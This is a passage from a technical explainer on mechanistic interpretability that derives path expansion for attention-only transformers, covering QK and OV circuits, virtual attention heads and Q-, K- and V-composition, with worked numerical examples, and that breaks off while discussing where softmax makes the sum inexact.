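# Exact path expansion and circuit diagrams as accounts of what a transformer computes

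## Transformers and the two ways of describing them

A transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence of symbols into predictions. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and it now underlies most large language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models read text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give a probability for every token that might come next. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network, called weights or parameters, to improve the predictions. Nobody writes the procedure that the trained network follows, and training doesn't produce an explanation of it.

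Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover that procedure from the weights and the intermediate values of the computation. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) used path expansion to rewrite simplified transformers as sums in which each term follows one route from an input token to an output score. This let them explain how models with at most two layers make their predictions. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced some of a larger model's layers with an approximation built from more interpretable parts, then drew attribution graphs, which show the steps that lead to one particular output. They cut each graph down to its most influential part before reading it.

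### One token's way through the network

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is small enough to follow in detail. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives the sizes of the smallest version of GPT-2: a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, 768 numbers for each token, 12 identical blocks, and room for 1,024 tokens. We can follow the last token, "is", in the prompt "The capital of France is", because the model predicts the next token at that position.

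The model first looks up "is" in a table, the embedding matrix $W_E$, and finds a vector of 768 numbers. It adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, since nothing else in the design would distinguish "is" in fifth place from "is" in first. The sum is the starting value of what Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream, a vector at each token position that all the layers share. Each layer reads the vector by multiplying it by a matrix of weights, then writes to it by adding its output, so every later layer reads the updated vector.

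Each block contains an attention layer followed by a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. The attention layer brings in information from other positions. The MLP works on one position at a time: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, in GPT-2 producing 3,072 numbers (the "neurons"), passes each of these through a fixed nonlinear function, and multiplies by another matrix to return to 768. If $x$ is the stream before a block, then

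$$x' = x + \mathrm{Attn}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(x').$$

After the last block, the model multiplies the stream by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which yields 50,257 scores called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing by the total, so the results are positive and add up to one. If training has gone well, "Paris" gets one of the highest probabilities. Adding 1 to the logit of "Paris" multiplies its odds relative to any other single token by about 2.7. When a logit is written as a sum of contributions, each contribution therefore multiplies these odds by $e$ raised to the power of that contribution.

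The remaining operation, normalization, keeps the numbers in a workable range. Layer normalization subtracts the average of a vector's entries, divides by a measure of their spread, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Its placement determines whether the stream remains a plain sum. Vaswani and colleagues normalized the stream itself after each addition, so the next layer no longer received a plain sum. GPT-2 normalizes only the copy that a layer reads, so the stream stays a running total. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the same placement in two much newer models, with a simpler normalization that divides by the root mean square of the entries.

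### How attention moves information

An attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel, twelve in each layer of GPT-2. Each head multiplies the stream at every position by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors of 64 numbers each: a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_j = W_K x_j$, and a value $v_j = W_V x_j$. As an aid to memory, the query can be read as a description of what would match position $i$, the key as a description of what position $j$ has to match against it, and the value as the information passed on from position $j$ if the match succeeds. The head computes the dot product of query and key, a single number that is large when the two vectors point the same way.

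The head divides that number by 8, the square root of the key's length. Vaswani and colleagues explained that if the entries of both vectors vary independently with variance 1, their dot product has variance 64, and scores that large would push the softmax into a region where training hardly changes it. The softmax then turns the scores for one position into weights. If a head at "is" scores "France" at 3, "capital" at 2, and the other three tokens at 0, the weights are about 0.66 for "France", 0.24 for "capital" and 0.03 for each of the rest.

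Doing this at every position gives a square table of weights, the attention pattern $A$, whose entry $A_{ij}$ is the share that position $i$ takes from position $j$. Most language models are decoder-only transformers, which lack the 2017 translation model's encoder, a separate stack that could attend to the whole source sentence. In a decoder-only transformer, no position can take anything from a later one. The model sets the scores for later positions to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into weights of zero. The first token of the prompt can therefore attend only to itself.

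What remains is a weighted average and one more multiplication. The head averages the value vectors with the weights from row $i$ of the pattern, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, and an output matrix $W_O$ carries the result back to the full width of the stream:

$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j.$$

The attention pattern determines which positions information comes from, and the product $W_O W_V$ determines what information is moved. For a given pattern, the head only multiplies by fixed matrices and adds. Apart from normalization, the only nonlinear step is the softmax that produces the pattern.

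### Heads as independent additions

Textbook accounts of attention do not make the heads look separate. In Vaswani and colleagues' formula, the layer glues the heads' results end to end into one long vector and multiplies it by one large output matrix, which seems to mix them all together. Elhage and colleagues showed in one line that no mixing takes place. In GPT-2 the large matrix has 768 columns, and each column multiplies exactly one entry of the long vector. The first 64 columns touch only the first head's result, the next 64 only the second's, and so on. Cut the matrix into twelve blocks along those lines and the product becomes a sum:

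$$\left[\,W_O^{1}\; W_O^{2}\; \cdots\; W_O^{12}\,\right]\begin{bmatrix} r^{1}\\ r^{2}\\ \vdots\\ r^{12}\end{bmatrix} \;=\; \sum_{h=1}^{12} W_O^{h}\, r^{h}.$$

The two forms are exactly equal. Programmers prefer the concatenated form because one large multiplication runs faster than twelve small ones. The additive form predates 2021. *Fast Transformer Decoding* (2019) describes projecting each head's output separately and then summing the results.

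This kind of independence is fairly narrow. Heads in the same layer read the same stream and don't receive each other's outputs, but a head in a later layer reads what they wrote to it. Heads are trained together, and Elhage and colleagues point out that a head may have a weight of zero for some job simply because another head already does it. Newer designs also share parts between heads. In gpt-oss-120b, the 64 query heads in each layer share 8 sets of keys and values. The layer's output is still a sum over heads, because each query head has its own attention pattern and its own block of the output matrix.

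### The stream as a running total

Once the heads are treated as separate additions, GPT-2's final stream vector at "is" can be written as a sum of 157 vectors: the initial embedding and one contribution from each of the 144 heads and 12 MLP layers. Unembedding multiplies this vector by a matrix, $W_U$, and matrix multiplication distributes over a sum. Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024) note in *Formulation*, a set of university course notes, that one can therefore move $W_U$ inside the sum and express every component's output in logits. Up to the scaling of the final normalization, the score for "Paris" is then a sum of 157 numbers that a person can rank.

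This decomposition is already useful, but it is shallow. A head in the tenth layer contributes one of the 157 numbers, and that number depends on the outputs of all nine earlier layers. To see how, one has to decompose the head's term further.

Studying the residual stream directly does not help much, because its individual coordinates have no particular meaning. Leaving normalization aside, one could rotate the whole 768-dimensional space, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, without changing the model's behavior. The stream also carries the output of many more neurons than it has dimensions. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so Elhage and colleagues count a hundred times as many neurons as dimensions in the earlier layers by the middle of a 50-layer model. Whatever a layer writes stays in the stream until something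 removes it, and they saw hints that some heads and neurons remove information by reading it and writing its negative. They concluded that it is better to multiply out the weights on either side of the stream than to study the stream itself. If one layer writes through a matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ and a later layer reads through $W_{\text{in}}$, the product $W_{\text{in}} W_{\text{out}}$ acts as a direct connection between them, however many layers lie in between.

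All of this assumes that each layer only adds to the stream, which some current models do not do. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a design that makes the stream several times wider and passes it through a mixing matrix between layers. The matrix has non-negative entries, and its rows and columns each sum to one, which keeps signals stable over many layers. An early contribution in such a model still reaches later layers, but it is mixed along the way, so any account of its route has to include the mixing.

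### What "attention-only" leaves out

Elhage and colleagues mostly studied transformers without MLP layers. They called this a very dramatic simplification and made it because attention heads posed problems that had not come up in earlier research on image networks, and because they had had much less success understanding MLPs. They also made what they considered more superficial changes, leaving out biases (constants added after a multiplication) and normalization. They omitted normalization only from their equations, and the models they trained did use it.

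Excluding embeddings, MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. With a stream of width $d$, a block's four attention matrices, taken over all heads, have $d^2$ entries each, or $4d^2$ together, and its two MLP matrices have $4d^2$ entries each, or $8d^2$ together. The MLP share of stored parameters is far higher in recent "mixture of experts" models, where each layer stores many alternative MLPs and applies only a few to any token. OpenAI lists 114.71 billion of gpt-oss-120b's 116.83 billion parameters under MLP and 0.96 billion under attention. But only 4 of the 128 experts in a layer act on a given token, so MLPs account for about 70 percent of the roughly 5.1 billion parameters in use at one time, close to the share in a standard transformer.

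Leaving out the MLPs loses more than their two-thirds share of the parameters suggests. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes attention as mainly routing and combining information across positions, while MLPs often transform features and retrieve facts. For example, one would look in an MLP for the association between "Paris" and "France". Because many attention heads use MLP outputs, Elhage and colleagues estimated that analyzing attention alone could account for less than the remaining third of a full model.

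### An exact account and a readable one

A transformer's weights and the few equations above describe it completely. Anyone who downloads gpt-oss-120b can compute its logits for any prompt that fits in its context window. But this description is nearly useless as an explanation, because the model has over a hundred billion weights and, as the rotation shows, hardly any of them means anything alone.

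A circuit diagram, by contrast, shows only part of what a model computes. Barez and colleagues use "circuit" to mean a subgraph of the model's computational graph: some of its components, or some of the features they represent, with arrows for the information that passes between them. A person can understand a drawing of a few heads and arrows, but Barez and colleagues list incompleteness first among the limits of mechanistic work. Researchers may find one pathway that contributes to a behavior and miss others that also contribute, and it is then hard to tell whether the one they found would have been enough.

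Path expansion lies between the equations and the circuit diagram. For an attention-only model, it keeps everything in the equations but rewrites it as terms that begin and end at tokens, which people can recognize, instead of at unlabeled coordinates. The result is still large, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that expanding their one-layer model left them with "a giant pile of cards". To draw a diagram from the expansion, someone has to choose which terms to keep.

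Small terms can have a large combined effect, so leaving them out of a circuit diagram can be a mistake, even though they are the obvious ones to drop. If forty paths each add 0.05 to the logit of "Paris", none of them would pass a threshold of 0.1, yet together they add 2, which multiplies the odds of "Paris" against any other token by more than seven. Large terms can also mislead. If two paths contribute +5 and −5 on one prompt, a diagram that omits both still gives the right score there, but it gives the wrong score on a prompt that changes only one of them. A diagram can therefore match the model's output without matching how the model computes it. However, a person can understand a diagram with ten arrows, and can test it by altering a component and checking whether the model's output changes as the diagram implies.

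## Path expansion: an attention-only transformer written as a sum of paths

Path expansion uses the rule that $(1+a)(1+b) = 1+a+b+ab$ for any $a$ and $b$. Each layer of an attention-only transformer is a factor of this kind. The 1 stands for the residual stream, which carries a vector past the layer unchanged, and $a$ stands for what the layer adds. Two layers therefore give four terms, one for each path: past both layers, through only the first, through only the second, and through both. Elhage and colleagues call this the path expansion trick.

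In a real model the factors are matrices, and each acts on all positions in the text at once. The notation has to show both what happens between positions and what happens to the vector at each position.

### Mixing positions and transforming vectors

A head's output matrix $W_O$ is fixed, so it can move inside the average of value vectors and merge with $W_V$ into one matrix, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. For a given attention pattern $A$, the head's output at position $i$ is then

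$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j .$$

Elhage and colleagues write this as $h(x) = (A \otimes W_{OV})\,x$. Here $A \otimes W$ means mixing positions by $A$ and transforming each vector by $W$. The order doesn't matter, because transforming vectors and then averaging them gives the same result as averaging them first. If the model transforms vectors without moving anything between positions, $A$ is the identity matrix, so the operation is written $\mathrm{Id} \otimes W$. Embedding and unembedding have this form.

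When one such operation follows another, the position matrices multiply each other and the vector matrices multiply each other:

$$(A_2 \otimes W_2)(A_1 \otimes W_1) = (A_2 A_1) \otimes (W_2 W_1).$$

The rest of the derivation needs only this rule and the distributive law.

Running a model in this form would be inefficient. In GPT-2, the merged matrix $W_{OV}$ has 768 × 768 = 589,824 entries, six times as many as $W_O$ and $W_V$ together, although everything the head moves still passes through only 64 numbers. The merged matrix is useful because it maps the stream at one position directly to the stream at another, skipping the 64 intermediate numbers, which have no fixed meaning.

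### Zero layers: the direct path

The simplest case is a transformer with no layers, which embeds a token and immediately unembeds it. Let $t_i$ be a vector with one entry per vocabulary item, equal to 1 for the token at position $i$ and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying $W_E$ by $t_i$ picks out that token's embedding, so the logits at position $i$ are $W_U W_E\, t_i$, and for the whole text

$$T = \mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U W_E .$$

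The product $W_U W_E$ is a table that gives each ordered pair of tokens a score for the second following the first. A model with only this term has no access to earlier tokens, so it can at best match bigram statistics, the frequencies with which one token follows another. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Barack", which "Obama" often follows. The match can only be approximate, because the table has a row and a column for each of 50,257 tokens but is computed through a residual stream of 768 dimensions.

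In training, $W_E$ and $W_U$ together come to map a token to its likely successors. Despite the name "unembedding", $W_U$ does not reverse $W_E$. If it did, the model would predict that every token repeats itself.

This term, the direct path, also appears in the expansion of every deeper model. In those models, other terms help predict some of the bigram statistics, and the direct path tends to represent pairs such as "Barack Obama" that don't follow from a general grammatical rule.

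The models that Elhage and colleagues trained add position information only when computing queries and keys, so their residual stream starts as just the token embedding. GPT-2's residual stream also starts with a position vector, so each path in its expansion would have a second version that starts from the position instead of the token.

### One layer: a term for every head

A single attention layer passes the stream along and adds the output of each head. With the embedding before it and the unembedding after it, the model is a product of three factors:

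$$T = (\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U)\Big(\mathrm{Id} + \sum_{h} A^h \otimes W_{OV}^h\Big)(\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_E).$$

Multiplying out the middle bracket gives

$$T = \mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U W_E \;+\; \sum_{h} A^h \otimes \big(W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\big).$$

With twelve heads, this is a sum of thirteen terms. The first is the direct path described earlier. Each of the others passes through one head. A token's embedding enters the residual stream at its own position, the head moves a transformed copy to another position, and the unembedding turns that copy into logits. The only approximation so far is leaving normalization out of the equations.

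Suppose that in "The capital of France is", one head at "is" gives "France" an attention weight of 0.66, and its matrix $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ has an entry of 5 for source "France" and output "Paris". Then "France" adds 0.66 × 5 = 3.3 to the logit of "Paris" through this head. The other four tokens contribute in the same way, each in proportion to its own weight, and the head's term is the sum of all five contributions.

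### The two circuits inside a head term

Each head term contains two separate tables. The matrix $W_U W_{OV}^h W_E$ is the head's OV circuit, and it gives the effect of a source token on every possible next token if the head attends to it fully. The second table is hidden in the attention pattern. The score between two positions is the dot product of a query and a key, and in a one-layer model both come straight from embeddings:

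$$s_{ij} = (W_Q W_E\, t_i)\cdot(W_K W_E\, t_j) = t_i^{\top}\big(W_E^{\top} W_{QK} W_E\big)\, t_j, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K .$$

($W_{QK}$ can absorb the division by 8.) The matrix in brackets is the QK circuit. It gives a score for every pair of a destination token, where the head writes, and a source token, from which it reads. It is a bilinear form, which means the score is linear in each token separately. As with $W_O$ and $W_V$, only the product of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ affects the output, so rotating the queries and keys together would not change any score.

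*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) calls the smaller matrices $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ the circuits and uses "full OV circuit" for the version that maps tokens to tokens. Only the full versions have rows and columns that correspond to tokens.

The two tables interact only through the attention weights. If two different destination tokens attend equally to "France", then "France" adds the same amounts to the logits at both positions. A one-layer model therefore stores what it learns as combinations of a source, a destination and an output token, which Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams.

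"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" justifies treating the QK and OV circuits separately with a thought experiment. We run the model once and record every attention pattern, then run it again using the recorded patterns instead of computing new ones. The second run gives exactly the same logits, but they are now a linear function of the tokens, because fixing the patterns removes the only softmax inside an attention-only model. This technique, called frozen attention, lets the expansion account fully for one prompt, but a different prompt generally has different patterns, which have to come from the QK circuits.

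### Two layers and virtual attention heads

A second layer adds another factor to the product. Writing $H_1$ and $H_2$ for the sets of heads in the two layers,

$$T = (\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U)\Big(\mathrm{Id} + \sum_{b \in H_2} A^{b} \otimes W_{OV}^{b}\Big)\Big(\mathrm{Id} + \sum_{a \in H_1} A^{a} \otimes W_{OV}^{a}\Big)(\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_E).$$

The first layer stands on the right because it acts first. Multiplying out gives three groups of terms:

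$$T = \mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U W_E \;+\! \sum_{h \in H_1 \cup H_2}\! A^h \otimes \big(W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\big) \;+\; \sum_{b \in H_2}\sum_{a \in H_1} \big(A^{b} A^{a}\big) \otimes \big(W_U W_{OV}^{b} W_{OV}^{a} W_E\big).$$

With twelve heads in each of two layers, the expansion has 169 terms, made up of one direct path, 24 single-head terms and 144 terms that pass through a head in each layer. The single-head terms for the second layer have the same form as those for the first. They describe what a second-layer head does with the original embeddings, as if the first layer had written nothing. The 144 two-head terms describe how second-layer heads respond to what the first layer wrote.

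Elhage and colleagues call each term in the last group a virtual attention head. It has the form of an ordinary head, with $A^{b}A^{a}$ as its attention pattern and $W_{OV}^{b}W_{OV}^{a}$ as its OV matrix. The product $A^{b}A^{a}$ is an attention pattern because multiplying two matrices with non-negative entries and rows that sum to one gives another such matrix, a fact that Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) use in *Attention is not all you need*. The product also keeps the ban on attending to later positions, since neither head moves information backward in the text.

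Virtual heads can have patterns that no single head has. If both heads attend to the previous token, the virtual head attends two tokens back. A head that finds the subject of a clause and another that finds the previous clause could together find the subject of the previous clause. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend to the previous token but none that attend two back, and they suggested that virtual heads may already supply any information from that token that helps prediction. They also pointed out that a real head has more capacity than some tasks need. It has one attention pattern and, typically, 64 or 128 dimensions for carrying information, far more than a model needs to note whether a text is in the past or the present tense. Virtual heads need no parameters of their own, so a model might use them for such small tasks. Both suggestions are speculation about what training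 could find, and the algebra shows only that the virtual-head terms exist.

### Four paths in numbers

We can check every term by hand in a very small model. The stream at each position is a single number, and the text has two positions, holding 1 and 2. The model has two layers with one head each, and we leave out the embedding and unembedding. Head 1 multiplies by 2, and at position 2 it attends to positions 1 and 2 with weights (0.5, 0.5). Head 2 multiplies by −1, and at position 2 it attends with weights (0.25, 0.75). Position 1 can attend only to itself.

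When we run the model layer by layer, head 1 adds 2 × 1 = 2 at position 1 and 2 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2) = 3 at position 2. The stream is now (3, 5). Head 2 then adds −(0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 5) = −4.5 at position 2, so the output there is 0.5.

The expansion gives the same number as a sum of four paths. The virtual head has an OV weight of −1 × 2 = −2, and its attention pattern at position 2 is 0.25 × (1, 0) + 0.75 × (0.5, 0.5) = (0.625, 0.375). Each path is linear in the inputs, so we can also split it by starting token.

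| Path to position 2 | From the first token | From the second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Head 1 only | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Head 2 only | −0.25 | −1.5 | −1.75 |
| Head 1, then head 2 | −1.25 | −1.5 | −2.75 |
| Sum | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Without the virtual head, the total would be 3.25 instead of 0.5, so the term that is easiest to overlook is also one of the largest here. At position 2, the virtual head gives the first token a weight of 0.625, more than either real head does, because there are two routes from the first token to position 2. Head 1 can process the first token in place and head 2 can then move the result, which contributes 0.25 × 1. Or head 1 can move the token to position 2 and head 2 can process it there, which contributes 0.75 × 0.5. Each entry of $A^{b}A^{a}$ sums such routes over all intermediate positions.

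The table also shows the difference between a head's direct contribution and the effect of deleting it, which are easy to confuse in a diagram. Head 1 contributes 3 directly to the output, but deleting it while holding head 2's pattern fixed would lower the output by only 0.25, from 0.5 to 0.25, because the deletion also removes the virtual head, which contributes −2.75.

### Three ways for heads to compose

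In the example, the second head's pattern was simply given. In a real model the pattern is itself a result of computation, and the first layer can affect it. An attention head reads the stream through three matrices, so it can pick up an earlier head's output in three ways. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) defines them by the matrix involved:

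- In Q-composition, the later head reads the earlier head's output through its query matrix, which changes what the later head looks for from a given position.
- In K-composition, it reads the output through its key matrix, which changes how well a source position matches incoming queries.
- In V-composition, it reads the output through its value matrix, which changes the information that the later head moves.

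Only V-composition produces the virtual heads in the expansion of the logits. When one head moves information and a later head moves it again, the result is equivalent to a single move, so the two attention patterns multiply into one pattern and the two OV matrices into one OV matrix. Q- and K-composition change the later head's attention pattern, and this effect cannot be written as such a product. When attention is frozen, the expansion does not show them at all, because the recorded patterns already include their effects.

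GPT-2 small provides examples of all three kinds of composition. In 2023 Wang and colleagues studied how it completes sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Alice" because Bob is the one giving. They identified 26 heads involved in this task by altering the signals between components and measuring the effect. Some of these heads detect the repetition of "Bob" and write into the values of "S-Inhibition heads", which is V-composition. The S-Inhibition heads write into the queries of "Name Mover heads" and steer them away from the repeated name, which is Q-composition. Heads that attend to the previous token write into the keys of induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, and this is K-composition.

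Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, tested whether these connections could be found without any intervention. They ran the model on 100 prompts, held its attention weights and neuron activations fixed at their values from each run, and traced the contributions to a head back through its queries, keys and values separately. For each of the three connections, the expected earlier heads appeared in the expected branch in at least 95 percent of traces, with a median rank of third or better. S-Inhibition heads appeared among the contributors to the Name Movers' queries in every trace, with a median rank of first, but among the contributors to the Name Movers' keys in 48 percent of traces, with a median rank of tenth.

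This is good evidence that the three kinds of composition describe distinct connections in a trained model, though GPT-2 has MLP layers and so is not attention-only. A component can contribute to a computation without being necessary for it. Chen and colleagues found that first-layer components received high credit on every prompt, including control prompts that did not contain the task, and they left the first layer out of their rankings of attention heads.

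One can also estimate composition from the weights alone. For V-composition, Elhage and colleagues divide the size of the product matrix by the sizes of its two factors,

$$\frac{\lVert W_{OV}^{b}\, W_{OV}^{a} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{OV}^{b} \rVert_F \,\lVert W_{OV}^{a} \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The ratio is zero if the later head's value matrix ignores everything the earlier head can write, and it never exceeds one. Replacing $W_{OV}^{b}$ with $W_{QK}^{b}$ gives the measure for K-composition, and replacing it with the transpose of $W_{QK}^{b}$ gives the one for Q-composition. Random matrices also overlap to some degree, so Elhage and colleagues subtract the amount expected from random matrices of the same shape. A high score means that one head is able to read from another. Whether it does so on a particular prompt also depends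 on the attention patterns and on what is in the stream.

### Expanding an attention score on both sides

Since Q- and K-composition act on attention scores, the scores need an expansion of their own. A second-layer head $b$ computes the score between positions $i$ and $j$ from the stream after the first layer:

$$s_{ij} = (x^1_i)^{\top} W_{QK}^{b}\, x^1_j .$$

The stream appears twice, once on the query side and once on the key side. On either side it is the sum of the original embedding and what the first-layer heads have added:

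$$x^1_i = W_E\, t_i + \sum_{a \in H_1} \sum_k A^{a}_{ik}\, W_{OV}^{a} W_E\, t_k .$$

Substituting this on both sides and multiplying out gives four kinds of terms. To keep them short, let $e_i = W_E t_i$ be the embedding at position $i$ and $r^a_i = \sum_k A^a_{ik} W^a_{OV} e_k$ what head $a$ has added there:

$$s_{ij} = e_i^{\top} W_{QK}^{b}\, e_j \;+\; \sum_{a} (r^{a}_i)^{\top} W_{QK}^{b}\, e_j \;+\; \sum_{a'} e_i^{\top} W_{QK}^{b}\, r^{a'}_j \;+\; \sum_{a}\sum_{a'} (r^{a}_i)^{\top} W_{QK}^{b}\, r^{a'}_j .$$

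The first term compares the token at $i$ with the token at $j$ and has the same form as the score of a first-layer head. The second group is Q-composition, the third is K-composition, and the last uses both. With twelve first-layer heads, there are 1 + 12 + 12 + 144 = 169 terms for each second-layer head.

Elhage and colleagues write each term as $A_q \otimes A_k \otimes W$. $A_q$ describes how information has moved between positions on the query side, $A_k$ does the same for the key side, and $W$ is the matrix that compares the two results. For pure K-composition, $A_q$ is the identity and $A_k$ is the earlier head's attention pattern.

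The added terms make the second layer's attention patterns more expressive than the first's. A first-layer score between two positions can depend only on their tokens and on positional information. If an earlier head has copied information about the preceding token into position $j$, the K-composition term compares the token at $i$ with the token at $j-1$. The later head can then attend to a position based on the token before it, as induction heads do.

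The two-position model can show the effect. After the first layer its stream is (1 + 2, 2 + 3), the first number in each sum being the original input and the second being head 1's addition. If head 2 multiplies query and key by some number $w$, its scores at position 2 are $5 \times 3 \times w$ for the first position and $5 \times 5 \times w$ for the second. Each product splits into four:

| Part of the score, in units of $w$ | First position | Second position |
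|---|---|---|
| Input with input | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Q-composition | 3 × 1 = 3 | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| K-composition | 2 × 2 = 4 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Both | 3 × 2 = 6 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Sum | 15 | 25 |

If $w$ is about 0.11, the scores differ by 1.1, and since $e^{1.1}$ is about 3, the weights are (0.25, 0.75), as in the example. Without the three composition rows, the scores would differ by only 0.22, and the weights would be about (0.45, 0.55). Head 2 would then add about −4.1 instead of −4.5, and the output would be 0.89 instead of 0.5. The table of four paths doesn't show how composition changes the weights, because it uses the finished attention pattern.

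Adding the same amount to every score in a row leaves the softmax unchanged, so a term affects attention only to the extent that it varies across source positions. Chen and colleagues therefore measure how strongly a component affects a later head's attention by computing the standard deviation, across source positions, of the component's contribution to the key side of the scores. To test this measure in a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, they removed components' outputs from the input of later attention layers and recorded how much worse the model predicted text. Within a layer, the rank correlation between the measure and the damage from removal was 0.86. But the removal also changed later heads' queries and values, so the test does not isolate the effect on key-side scores.

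A two-layer model can therefore be described exactly in stages. The tokens determine the first layer's scores, and the softmax turns these into patterns. Given those patterns, each second-layer score is a sum of 169 terms, and another softmax turns these scores into the second layer's patterns. Given both layers' patterns, the logits are a sum of 169 path terms. Both counts are 169 because each comes from multiplying two sums of thirteen terms each.

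Taylor (2024), in *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability*, gets a different count, ten terms for two layers. He treats each layer's heads as one block, which alone would give four terms for the logits, but he also splits the second layer's queries and keys. Two of the ten terms bypass the second layer, one passing through the first layer and the other bypassing both. The other eight go through the second layer, whose queries, keys and values can each come from the original stream or from the first layer (2 × 2 × 2 = 8). Taylor adds that this combined expansion isn't strictly true as written, because the softmax acts on the whole score, not on each term separately.

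### How many terms there are

Each further layer multiplies the number of paths. A path can go through any one of a layer's $H$ heads or bypass the layer, so $L$ layers give

$$(1+H)^L$$

paths from token to logit. An attention-only model with GPT-2's 12 layers of 12 heads would have $13^{12}$, or about $2.3 \times 10^{13}$. Dong and colleagues derived the same structure before Elhage and colleagues did, and in their version the bypass is simply another head, numbered zero, whose pattern and weight matrix are both the identity. They count the paths that go through exactly $l$ heads as

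$$\binom{L}{l} H^l .$$

With 12 layers of 12 heads, the expansion has one direct path, 144 paths through a single head, 9,504 through two and 380,160 through three. About three quarters of all paths pass through a head in at least eleven of the twelve layers.

Adding up the heads' direct contributions, as in the earlier decomposition of GPT-2's final stream, gives the same sum in fewer, larger terms. In the attention-only version, the number that a tenth-layer head adds to the logit of "Paris" is the sum of $13^9$ (about 10.6 billion) path terms, one for each route from a token through the first nine layers to that head. Attention scores have even more terms because the expansions of the query and key sides are multiplied together. A score for a single head in the twelfth layer has $13^{22}$ terms, about $3.2 \times 10^{24}$. An ordinary run of the model computes these sums without listing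 their terms, because it works with the factored form.

The number of paths also depends on how finely one divides the model. *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses whole layers as the unit. This gives an exact sum of $2^L$ paths when all $L$ layers are linear (4,096 for twelve layers), and a similar sum plus a remainder when they are nonlinear. A finer division could split every path by its starting token, as in the table for the two-position model, or even by each position it passes through.

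Whether the expansion helps explain a model depends on how unevenly its terms contribute. Dong and colleagues give one reason to expect short paths to dominate. They proved that in a network made only of attention layers, with no bypass and sufficiently small weights, the vectors at different positions become identical extremely fast with depth. Their experiments showed the same collapse well outside the range the proof covers. They inferred that attention networks with a bypass rely heavily on short paths and behave like a collection of shallow networks. This inference is plausible but indirect, because the theorem does not directly apply to a long path in a model with a bypass. The attention patterns along that path are computed from the full stream, which the short paths keep varied.

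Taylor offers another reason. A head in GPT-2 writes to at most 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions and reads from equally small parts of it, so most pairs of heads in different layers could interact very little, and the terms for those pairs would be close to zero. But he also notes that the twelve heads in a layer have 12 × 64 = 768 dimensions between them, as many as the whole stream. If each head makes significant use of its share, a fair number of heads in every layer must interact with heads in the layer before. He concludes that researchers have to check in each case whether a few low-order terms explain most of a model's behavior.

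## Where the sum stops being exact: softmax, normalization and MLP layers

Path expansion is exact for an attention-only transformer without normalization, if we take its attention patterns as given. Nearly all language models in use have both normalization and MLP layers. Researchers still call many decompositions of these models exact, but they use the word for four different claims.

| Claim | What stays fixed | Where the sum equals the model's output |
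|---|---|---|
| Identity for every input | Only the weights | On every prompt |
| Linearity under frozen attention | Also the attention patterns | On prompts that produce those patterns, if attention is the only nonlinear step |
| Identity on one input | Also the nonlinear parts of normalization and MLPs | On the prompt that supplied the values |
| Approximation with a remainder | Depends on the method | Nowhere in general, until one adds the remainder |

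Squaring a number shows how these claims differ. The equation $(a+b)^2 = a^2 + 2ab + b^2$ is true for all $a$ and $b$. We can also read $x^2$ as $x$ times $x$ and freeze one factor at 3. That gives $3x$, which is linear and correct at $x = 3$, but at $x = 4$ it gives 12 instead of 16. The tangent line $6x - 9$ is also correct at 3, and at 4 it gives 15, which is short by $(x-3)^2 = 1$. We can use the frozen version to split up the value at 3, and the tangent to estimate how the value changes near 3.

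Splitting an attention layer into heads is exact for every input. The staged description of an attention-only model is also exact, as long as the QK circuits recompute the attention patterns for each prompt. If we freeze the patterns from one prompt, the resulting linear function can fail badly on other inputs.

For example, the two-position model from the previous section gave an output of 0.5 for inputs 1 and 2. With attention frozen, the output is −0.5 times the first input plus 0.5 times the second, which reproduces that 0.5 exactly. If the second input rises to 3 and head 1 still averages the two positions, this linear function predicts that the output will rise to 1. In the real model, head 2's weights shift from (0.25, 0.75) to about (0.04, 0.96), and the output falls to 0.18.

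### Softmax: scores add, attention weights do not

An attention score is a sum of terms, but because of the softmax, each term's effect on the attention weights depends on the other terms. Suppose a head has two source positions, where the second has a score of 0 and the first has a score made up of two terms of 2 each. With neither term, the first source gets a weight of 0.50. Adding one term raises the weight to 0.88, and adding the other raises it to 0.98. The two terms are equal, but whichever we add first raises the weight by 0.38, and the other raises it by 0.10.

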